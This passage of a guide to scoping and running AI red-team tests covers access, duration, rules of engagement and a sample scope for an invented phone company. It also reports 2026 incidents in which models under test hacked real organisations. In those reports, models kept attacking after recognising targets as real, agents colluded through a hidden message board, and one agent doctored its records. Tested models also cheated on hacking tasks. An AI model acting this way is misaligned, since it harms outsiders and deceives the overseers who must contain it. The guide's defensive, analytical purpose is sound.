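Experts also disagree about how deep the access needs to be. Charnock and colleagues think white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, because testers who work on the internals can uncover abilities they would miss through prompting. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for a company that would have to grant such access, think red teaming at the four stages effectively assesses the risks of releasing a model. They consider deeper access useful for other work, such as research into how models function.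 If the developer plans to let anyone download the weights, Charnock and colleagues have the better argument, because attackers will have white-box access too. For a shopping assistant, testers would probably find more by reading the source code of its connectors than by examining the model's internals.

Deeper access also gives the testers, or anyone who steals their passwords, more to take. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, but warn that even someone who can only send queries may collect enough answers to train an imitation. They call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats are still theoretical. Owners can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their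 own servers, having testers work through a controlled interface and setting the testers' accounts to expire automatically.

### How long the test should last

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that a team with three weeks or less will often find only the obvious flaws, because it has no time to design new methods or repeat tests that failed.

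Short tests can still be useful, as FAR.AI's 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent showed. But an owner who grants deep access for five days will probably waste much of it, because the testers will spend the week learning their way around. Testers can also lose days to a login that doesn't work or a question nobody answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation, and the contract can specify that the test period begins only when the testers have working access.

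### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the agreed limits on what testers may do. According to a commentary in SC Media, the rules for a conventional penetration test cover the targets, excluded systems, credentials, conditions for stopping the test, the duty to report any contact with live data, and terms for keeping and destroying evidence.

A stop condition is an event after which testers must stop and call the owner. Even a tired tester should be able to recognise it. For example, "stop if you see a customer who isn't on the test list" is much easier to follow than "stop if the risk becomes unacceptable".

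The owner also decides how testers connect to the system and record their work. Testers can send thousands of attacks automatically through an API, a connection for computer programs, but they need the ordinary product to see what a customer would see. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI often gives open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks. More structured tests may come with specific threat models and a set format for findings. Testers typically record the prompt, the answer, the type of risk, how serious it is and why they rated it that way. If the owner later disputes a rating, it can check their reasoning. Some testers will have to read disturbing material for weeks, so the terms should also cover informed consent, fair pay and mental health support.

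### Dangerous findings and what testers may do with them

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm, such as a working jailbreak or a list of unfixed weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours, and they rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high. The contract should name the people who may read the full findings and prohibit putting working attacks in email or in any bug tracker that the whole company can search.

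Too much secrecy prevents others from checking the work. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much transparency as possible, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the paper makes an exception for sensitive details, such as biological or cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks. An owner and a team can therefore agree to publish the general method and the results but withhold the attacks. They should settle the publication and redaction terms before the team finds anything embarrassing.

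Testers may also gain from what they learn. Ahmad and colleagues warn that people with early access to a model may get an unfair advantage in research or business. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Hurel and colleagues propose non-compete clauses and a ban on logging the model's answers to train an imitation. Few honest testers would object to the ban, but a broad non-compete clause could drive away the best teams, whose skill comes partly from attacking many similar products. A narrower clause could bar testers from using confidential details, and from publishing or selling work based on the early access until a set date.

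### Keeping a record of every run

Testers can follow every rule and still work in a faulty environment. Suppose an evaluator discovers in November that a wrong setting left its supposedly isolated test machines connected to the internet. A client whose test ran in September needs to know whether its runs used those machines, because the runs may have reached somebody else's systems and the results may be wrong.

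The SC Media commentary, written after AI models under test reached real systems in 2026, proposes contract terms for such incidents. The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguard settings, whether other clients shared the environment, and where the evidence is stored. If the evaluator later found a serious defect in an environment used for a client's runs, it would have to notify that client, even if it found the defect during someone else's test. The client could also ask the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration.

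According to the commentary, most existing clauses wouldn't require this notice because they apply only when something happens to the client's own data, passwords or test. The proposal seems sensible, and it should take little extra work if the evaluator starts keeping records before it needs them. But an evaluator with a reputation to protect will be tempted to decide that a defect wasn't serious enough to report. OpenAI has said it will review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, lowered safeguards, stop conditions and incident notification.

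The proposal also conflicts with the data-destruction clauses that Hurel and colleagues recommend, because an evaluator that has destroyed everything can't check its old runs. To resolve this, the evaluator could keep the run records, which contain dates and settings but no attacks, and the client could keep the transcripts.

### A one-page scope for an invented company

Tarn Mobile is an invented phone company with two million customers. Its new AI agent answers customers by chat and email. The agent can look up accounts, refund up to £100 and order a replacement SIM card, which moves the customer's number to a new phone. Anyone who controls the number can receive the security codes that some banks send by text, so a thief would value a replacement SIM far more than a refund. Tarn rents the underlying model from a large developer. Tarn hires three testers for 20 working days on the following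 terms.

| Item | Terms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can anyone except the account holder get a SIM card, a refund or personal data? | A thief can profit from all of these. Tarn's own staff can check for rude or inaccurate answers |
| Attackers | A stranger who knows a customer's name and number, a customer who wants to get into other accounts, or someone who hides instructions in an email. Each has up to 50 accounts and three months | The limits help testers judge which attacks are realistic. Dishonest employees would need a separate test |
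| Included | Chat, email, the agent, its connectors to billing and SIM orders, and its credential store | A thief could combine small flaws in different parts |
| Excluded | The model developer's servers, the payment company, real customers and shop staff | Tarn can't give permission for other companies, and its customers and shop staff haven't agreed to take part |
| Version | 18 days before launch on a full copy of the system with 500 made-up customers, then two days on the live service using test accounts | Testers can safely cause damage in the copy, but only the live service shows whether Tarn's fraud team notices them |
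| Access | Three days with only what a customer sees, then the agent's instructions, permissions, logs and connector code | The first days show how far a stranger gets quickly. After that, guesswork would waste the fee |
| Account bans | Off in the copy and on in the live service. Testers count the flags they set off | Bans would interrupt the work, but Tarn needs to know whether they would have stopped a thief |
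| Stop and call | A real customer's name appears, or the copy contacts an address that isn't on the agreed list | Either event means that the test has crossed its boundary |
| Urgent findings | A phone call to a named manager within four hours, with full details for five named people only | A thief could use a SIM flaw to get into bank accounts, and the details would show how |
| Records | The testers' firm keeps run records for two years and reports any serious defect in an environment Tarn's runs used within three days. Tarn keeps the transcripts, and the testers delete theirs after 90 days | Tarn can investigate a problem that comes to light later, and fewer people hold working attacks |
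| End of access | Every test account expires at 6 p.m. on the last day it is needed | A thief could use a forgotten account |
| Publication | The testers may publish a summary without working attacks 90 days after they report, and must disclose any important cuts Tarn required | Tarn has time to make repairs but can't delay publication forever |

Tarn can stop changing its own software during the test, but it may have no control over the rented model. If the developer updates the model on the tenth day, some earlier attacks may stop working and new ones may become possible. The run records should therefore include the model's version each day, and the contract could allow a few extra days to repeat the most important attacks after an update.

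If Tarn could pay for only ten days, it should drop refunds and the first three days of customer-only access and concentrate on SIM cards. If it instead kept all three goals and saved money by giving the testers only the chat window, they might report thoroughly on what people can talk the agent into doing, but Tarn still wouldn't know whether a stranger could get a SIM card by sending an email.

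## Running the test without harming outsiders

Tarn's terms define what the testers may attack during their 20 days but let them decide how to spend the time. Most engagements go through similar phases, during which a careless team can hurt people who never agreed to take part.

### From first look to urgent phone call

The testers begin by learning the system. At Tarn, they do this first as ordinary customers and then with inside information. They should produce a map of every route to a replacement SIM card and what the agent checks along each one. Without one, they may spend the fee attacking whatever they already know how to attack.

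In open exploration, the team tries many things briefly, such as hiding instructions in an email or posing as a customer who has lost a phone. Most attempts fail, but the team keeps a list of anything odd. After about a week, it picks the few leads that might reach a SIM card and spends more time attacking those.

If the defenders block a focused attack, the owner can give the testers a foothold and let them continue from there. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this in one of two tests of ordinary computer networks described in Bennet's *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (2026). At one organisation, CISA's team broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first intrusion, so the team continued as if an attacker were already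 inside, which let it test the organisation's inner defences as well.

An attack on an AI system may work once by luck, so the testers then confirm it by repeating it, perhaps 50 times, and a colleague tries to reproduce it from the written notes alone. They should do only what is needed to prove the flaw. One SIM order for a made-up customer is enough, and they don't need to read the other 499 records.

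The testers report a severe flaw as soon as they have confirmed it, which at Tarn means a phone call within four hours. If Tarn repairs the flaw at once, the testers should note when, because their later results will come from a changed system.

Automated attackers are most useful in exploration and confirmation, where the number of attempts matters. A tool like GPT-Red could take one hostile email that works and try thousands of variations overnight. People are better at learning the system, because they can work out why a thief would prefer a SIM card to a refund. They are also better at seeing that two apparently harmless flaws could be dangerous together, as CAISI's testers did. And people usually notice when they have gone outside the limits of the test, whereas in 2026 several AI models either didn't notice or noticed and continued.

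### One invented name, four clients

Irregular, a security firm, measures how well AI developers' models can hack. The model attacks a simulated company, so this isn't red teaming in the narrow sense. But a red team that uses an automated attacker also risks attacking the wrong target.

One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers made up the company's name without noticing that it matched a real but little-known internet domain. The test environment also had internet access. Models usually stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs they attacked the real site.

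Anthropic was the first client to disclose this. It had begun searching its old records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

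In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the organisation whose name Irregular had accidentally used. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs but continued the attack.

In a different scenario, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, and Mythos 5 then entered that company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped. The first two victims Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything.

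Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, and OpenAI published its account on 4 August. An OpenAI model had broken into a real website that had the same name as the invented company, and had operated the site using credentials it found. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, though its audit was still under way.

Meta's case became public through the press on 6 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service, and it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The quoted statement doesn't mention any changes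 to the victim's systems.

Google confirmed its case in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that in May the Gemini model guessed a password to enter a real company's service and used login details from public records to enter systems at two others. Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. But a check that stops a model after it has entered an outsider's system can only limit the harm.

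### Where the accounts differ

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that its spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the open internet connection was the common cause. In that case, a more careful choice of name would have prevented at most four of Anthropic's six bad runs.

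The companies also describe the open connection differently. OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. Anthropic does too, but it also refers to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and it had told its models they had no internet access. A contractor can correct a wrong setting on its own, but to prevent a misunderstanding, both sides have to write down what the environment allows and check it. Irregular now plans to do more of this with its customers.

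Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into a real site so poorly protected. That is reasonable as a point about skill, but the models also differed in restraint. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the target was real, while Anthropic's newest model stopped and Gemini reportedly did too. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

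The accounts also do not establish how many organisations the models broke into. The four clients' figures add up to eight, but Irregular says several clients' models attacked the same domain, so the true number is lower.

### Why nobody saw it in the logs

Reviewers normally search logs for suspicious behaviour, but in a hacking test almost everything the model does looks suspicious, because it has been told to attack. Irregular says that most monitoring tools flag the legitimate attacks as well. An attack on a real company looks much like an attack on a simulated one, and the attacks on real companies usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

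The schedule made careful reading harder. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Checking 5,000 runs at ten minutes each would take one person about 833 hours, so finishing within 72 hours would require 12 people working around the clock.

Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. That sounds reassuring until we multiply it by the number of runs. At one in 10,000, the formula for repeated attacks puts the chance of at least one incident in a campaign of 5,000 runs at:

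1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%

If four clients each commission a campaign of that size, there is about an 86% chance that at least one has an incident. To bring the risk for a single campaign below 1%, the rate would have to fall to about one in 500,000.

These figures are only a guide because the runs aren't independent. They share an environment, so incidents will cluster if its isolation fails and won't happen if it works. Irregular's rate is also an average over many simulations, and the rate in the faulty scenario was presumably higher.

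But the reviewers could have done a much easier check and looked for any connection to an outside address. In a test that should have no internet access, such a connection is a fault whatever the model is doing with it. When Anthropic searched specifically for internet access, it found all three incidents by the next day. Evidence of the earliest, from April, had been in its records for about three months.

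### The same hazard without a contractor

Organisations that run their own tests have had similar accidents. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face began in an internal evaluation, and UK AISI had an incident in July. Isolation failed in different ways in the three cases.

| | Irregular's environment | OpenAI's internal test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Closed, but the agents broke through | Open on purpose |
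| First known activity outside the test | April | 26 May | 25 July |
| What led to the discovery | Anthropic's search of old records | An alert about OpenAI's own credentials on 19 July | An alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July |

OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents meant to work alone had been leaving each other messages on an internal software package service since May. They also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

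The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security team closed one route, rebuilt the service and let the evaluations resume. The team did not understand that the agents had been cooperating or how far they had got. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The next day, one of them broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. From 11 July they attacked Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test four days later.

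Some of the problems the agents were stuck on may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Many agents already had the answer the scorer required, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the scorer would require more.

UK AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both running without the usual filters against cyber misuse. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer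 rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, more than 800 times Irregular's upper figure, but UK AISI's agents didn't necessarily behave that much worse. They had open internet access by design and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible within the rules. UK AISI also counted many kinds of unsanctioned actions, whereas the public accounts of Irregular's tests focus on break-ins.

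An owner therefore can't avoid the hazard by testing in-house. But hiring a contractor adds the risk that a single error will reach all its clients. Irregular's environment exposed outsiders to models from four developers over about three months. Sharing a contractor can also help clients learn about faults. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. A buyer should ask which other clients use the same environment and make sure that the contract's notification terms cover faults found in those clients' tests.

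### Keeping the attack inside the test

Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but it was still only a plan when the company's co-founder, Omer Nevo, was interviewed for Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. In the meantime, Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

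In October, three US agencies, including CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, issued more detailed advice. Their ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but much of the advice also suits smaller tests. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

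Before the test, someone should try to connect to the internet from every machine the attacker can reach. Believing that the environment is closed, as Anthropic did, is not enough. If an agent needs outside access, the agencies recommend a short list of permitted addresses and a monitored gateway. But OpenAI's package service shows that an agent can get out through the gateway itself, so it is safer to copy the necessary tools into the test network and leave that network with no outside connection.

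Cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic. Irregular and UK AISI both argue that real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. This matters when testers want to know how much damage a model could do, but it matters less for a product like Comet, because testers can build hostile web pages inside the test network. UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

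Engineers need to check the name of a fictional company before every run, because someone may have registered it since they chose it. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register, although a model may then infer that the target is fake. Tarn's 500 made-up customers also need phone numbers and email addresses, and if any of those belong to real people, the agent may write to them. Tarn can avoid this by using numbers it has never issued and addresses on a domain it owns.

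The instructions to an automated attacker should state truthfully whether it has internet access, list what is out of bounds and allow it to report that it can't finish. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. These instructions are worth writing because they take almost no effort. An owner shouldn't rely on them, though, because Opus 4.7 kept going after identifying the target as real.

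Monitoring must be fast enough to interrupt a test. UK AISI caught its incident through general security monitoring and is now building a system to monitor evaluations live and block actions if needed. Testers can also plant canaries, which are files or credentials that no agent should touch unless it has left its permitted area. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists canaries among the agencies' suggestions.

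Someone must also be able to stop the whole test, and must have practised doing so. UK AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, which is quick for a human response. But Mythos 5's malicious software was public for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. The system should therefore stop a run automatically if monitoring fails or if one of the most dangerous events occurs, such as a connection to an unlisted address. A person can decide later whether it was a false alarm.

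After a test is stopped, there is pressure to restart it. OpenAI's restart in early July was the most damaging decision in its case, because the agents reached Hugging Face only afterwards. The agencies advise operators to check the monitoring, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism before restarting, and to continue only if senior leaders accept the risk. The staff should also be able to explain how the attacker got out, because otherwise they don't know whether they have closed the route.

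Finally, the testers should keep the records where the attacker can't alter them. In UK AISI's test, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after somebody challenged it. An agent could also alter logs stored on a machine it controls, and nobody could then repeat the kind of search that Anthropic made in July.

### Looking after the testers

Testers can be harmed even when the system stays contained. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage suicide or write a rape threat, someone has to ask it to, often hundreds of times in different words, and then read the answers closely enough to grade them. Content moderators also read disturbing material, but testers have to write it too. A week spent thinking like an abuser may be harder to put out of mind than a week spent looking for software flaws.

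The schedule must not compromise the consent, pay and mental health support that Ahmad and colleagues recommend. Testers should know the subject before they accept a job and be able to drop that job without losing the rest of their work. The team leader can rotate people through the worst topics and limit the hours anyone spends on them each day. Support should continue after the contract ends, since distress may appear later and freelancers have no employer to turn to.

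Automated attackers can do some of this work by generating many variations of an abusive request, and a filter can sort the answers so that people read only a sample or the doubtful cases. Someone still has to check that the filter sorts them correctly. For some material, the law restricts who may do the work or forbids it entirely. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, even to test a safeguard, so a system's owner needs legal advice before any tester, human or automated, tries to produce them.

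## Reading the results, including a test that finds nothing

At the end of the 20 days, Tarn Mobile's testers hand over a list of flaws or a statement that they found none. Tarn could overestimate a flaw that looks alarming but is of little use to a thief. It could also take a report of no flaws as evidence that the system is secure, even if the test had little chance of finding any.

### What a finding is worth to an attacker

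Suppose the testers report two flaws in Tarn's customer-service agent.

| | Refund flaw | SIM flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 50 runs | 45 | 6 |
| Access the testers used | The source code of the billing connector | An ordinary email account |
| Could they repeat it as a stranger? | No, after two days of trying | Yes |
| What a thief gains | Up to £100 | The customer's phone number, and perhaps a bank account |

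Tarn should fix the SIM flaw before the refund flaw, even though a report that ranks flaws by success rate would put the refund flaw first. If a stolen number is worth £2,000 to a thief on average, and 12% of attempts on a SIM card succeed, each attempt is worth £240. An attempt on a refund is worth at most £90, and only to somebody who has seen the code.

Six successes in 50 runs give a rate of 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. If attempts are independent, a thief who sends 20 emails has a 92% chance of at least one success at the 12% rate and a 64% chance at 5%. Either chance is high enough that Tarn would gain little by paying for another week of runs to measure the rate more exactly.

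Whoever reproduces an attack should also check that it worked in the way the report claims. This matters most with automated attackers. UK AISI gave five leading models hacking tasks with clear rules and an intended solution. All five cheated in some runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If an automated attacker reported that it had obtained a SIM card by email when it had used an administrator's password left in Tarn's test copy, Tarn would fix the wrong thing.

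Readers also need to know what a percentage measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives two measures of resistance to agent hijacking. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repetition explains part of the gap between Astra's two results, because a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would grow to about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The rest presumably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

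OpenAI graded the severity of a jailbreak by measuring first how much prohibited behaviour it unlocked, and then how much of the model's ability remained. The second measurement is necessary because a jailbreak can make a model comply but leave it too impaired to give useful answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

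### What 300 failures prove

Now suppose the testers draw 300 requests at random from a large pool, try each one once, and never get a SIM card. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A rate above 1% would make the result even less likely, so statisticians give about 1% as the 95% upper bound. In general, after n independent failures the bound is the value of p that solves:

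(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Independent failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes that this allows in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A product with millions of users can pass 300 trials and still fail thousands of times. Trials give less evidence if they aren't independent. If each wording of an attack nearly always works or nearly always fails, trying ten wordings 30 times each gives an amount of evidence closer to ten trials than to 300.

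The bound applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests, and attackers don't draw theirs at random. If one wording in a million always got a SIM card, three hundred random trials would miss it 99.97% of the time. An attacker who found it, or bought it from someone who had, would succeed on every attempt. No realistic number of random trials gives much protection against this. In a related case study from November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned that the choice of attacks in an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitoring system is reliable.

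How much a null result should reassure the owner depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Say Tarn's managers think, before the test, that there is a 60% chance that a stranger can get a SIM card. If the team would find such a route 70% of the time, a null result lowers the chance to:

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) ≈ 31%

If the team would find the flaw only 20% of the time, the chance that it exists falls only to 55%. Nobody knows these detection rates exactly, but a team's record on comparable products gives a rough idea. UK AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so its failure to find one in a new system would be strong evidence that the system was unusually hard to break. The same result from a firm that often finds nothing would be much weaker evidence.

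Four private red-teaming firms tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra before its release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This null result is more informative because the firms had tested OpenAI's models before and could see which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt, which an ordinary user can't. However, OpenAI's description of their work omits the hours spent and the number of attempts. The firms may also have found weaker jailbreaks, since OpenAI reports only that they found none that met its criteria.

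Four outside firms found nothing, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it added mitigations for them. Its internal attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. The jailbreaks may not have met the criteria that OpenAI applied to the outside firms, or OpenAI may have fixed them before the firms looked. Either way, the firms' results didn't show that Astra had been free of jailbreaks.

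A test that finds no jailbreaks also doesn't show whether the model will answer harmful requests without one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, took requests it thought a model should refuse and sent them to the safeguarded version of Astra. Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its answers to the other 17% may have been fairly harmless, since SecureBio has noted that such answers vary in risk, but an attacker could have got them just by asking.

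### Effort to break

Effort to break, the work an attacker must do before the first serious success, is a more useful measure than pass or fail. Testers can count it in expert hours, money or flagged attempts. If they find nothing, they can still report the effort they spent as a minimum, such as "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours", which was roughly the outcome of Anthropic's invited bounty.

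UK AISI has published the clearest figures of this kind, for models released up to October 2025. Davies (2025) gave more in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing. The 2026 figures come from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), OpenAI's card for Astra, and a blog post by the security vendor Penligent that summarises the system card for GPT-5.6.

| Source | System and area | Effort before a universal jailbreak |
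|---|---|---|
| AISI | The earlier of two leading systems, biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a publicly known attack |
| AISI | A leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new attack |
| Davies | Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes for some, about 5 hours for others |
| Penligent | GPT-5.6 before launch, cyber misuse | A few hours for some; UK AISI found at least one in every round |
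| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, chemical, biological and cyber attacks | None found below an estimated $14,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra before launch, four private firms | None that met the criteria; no hours given |

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours is roughly fortyfold. If each figure comes from a single search, luck could explain some of it. If a search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, however long it has already lasted, a single 7-hour result is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. But under the same assumption, two equally hard systems would show a gap this large in favour of the later one only about 2% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

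UK AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. In data from a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks worked. Buyers therefore can't assume that a newer or more capable model is harder to break.

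A figure for one kind of misuse also may not apply to another. According to Davies, breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their defences on biological weapons, so Tarn may learn nothing about refunds or SIM cards from a reassuring number in a system card.

UK AISI's experts could develop some universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, and a few hours of expert time costs far less than $14,000. FAR.AI, which ran the same tests on four models, found none on GPT-5.6 Sol below that price. The results most likely differ because OpenAI reproduced and mitigated UK AISI's specific attacks before release, and FAR.AI tested the model after those fixes. UK AISI may also have had more skilled attackers or, as in its earlier work with OpenAI, inside information about the safeguards. UK AISI expected further red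 teaming to uncover similar attacks, so the $14,000 figure may not last.

Measuring effort in dollars rather than hours lets an owner compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. If $14,000 is the top of that range, somebody could break the weakest model for less than $140. But even $14,000 isn't much for a gang that expects thousands from each stolen phone number. Only the first attacker has to pay it, because anyone who receives a working universal jailbreak can use it almost for free until the owner notices. Owners should therefore consider the effort needed to break a model together with how quickly they can detect an attack and fix the flaw.

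Automation may soon make expert hours a poor measure of a defence's strength. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With a tool like this, an attack may need little expert time but many attempts, and the owner's monitoring may flag a lot of them. Testers should record expert hours, money spent and attempts flagged, because a defence can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

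### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that search the same system can estimate how many flaws they both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see what share are marked.

Suppose Tarn's internal team finds 40 flaws and the outside team, working separately, finds 25. Ten flaws are on both lists. The outside team has therefore found 10 of the 40 flaws that the staff know about, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the flaws, then its 25 are a quarter of the total:

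40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different flaws, so about 45 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. With 8 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 125, and with 12 it would be about 83. A standard 95% range for the total, using Tarn's figures, is about 60 to 130.

Even a rough estimate can help Tarn decide whether to pay for another round. A third team as good as the outside team should find about a quarter of the 45, or 11 new flaws, though the remaining flaws are probably harder to find than the first ones. Tarn can weigh the value of fixing 11 flaws against another fee.

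The calculation assumes that the system doesn't change between the two searches, that the teams don't influence each other, and that someone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. If Tarn counts every wording of a malicious email as a separate flaw, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be enormous. The calculation also assumes that all flaws are about equally easy to find, which is almost never true.

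If some flaws are easier to find, both teams will tend to find those, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low. For example, Tarn's agent might contain 200 flaws, 20 of them easy to find and 180 hard. The internal team finds 16 easy ones and 24 hard ones, and the outside team finds 10 easy ones and 15 hard ones. On average, they will share 8 easy flaws and 2 hard ones. The totals are 40, 25 and 10, as before, so the estimate is still 100, but both teams have missed 145 flaws.

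The opposite error occurs when the teams search different places. Suppose there are only 75 flaws, 50 in the chat system and 25 in the connectors. The staff find 35 in chat and 5 in the connectors, while the outsiders find 10 in chat and 15 in the connectors. Their expected overlap is 7 in chat and 3 in the connectors, so the totals and the estimate are the same again, but this time only 20 flaws remain unseen. Tarn can reduce the error by making a separate estimate for each part of the system, although the numbers in each part may be too small for those estimates to be of much use.

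Flaws that neither team could find, perhaps for lack of a biologist or the right access, don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out. Easy flaws also push the estimate down, so an owner whose teams searched the same places should usually treat it as a minimum.

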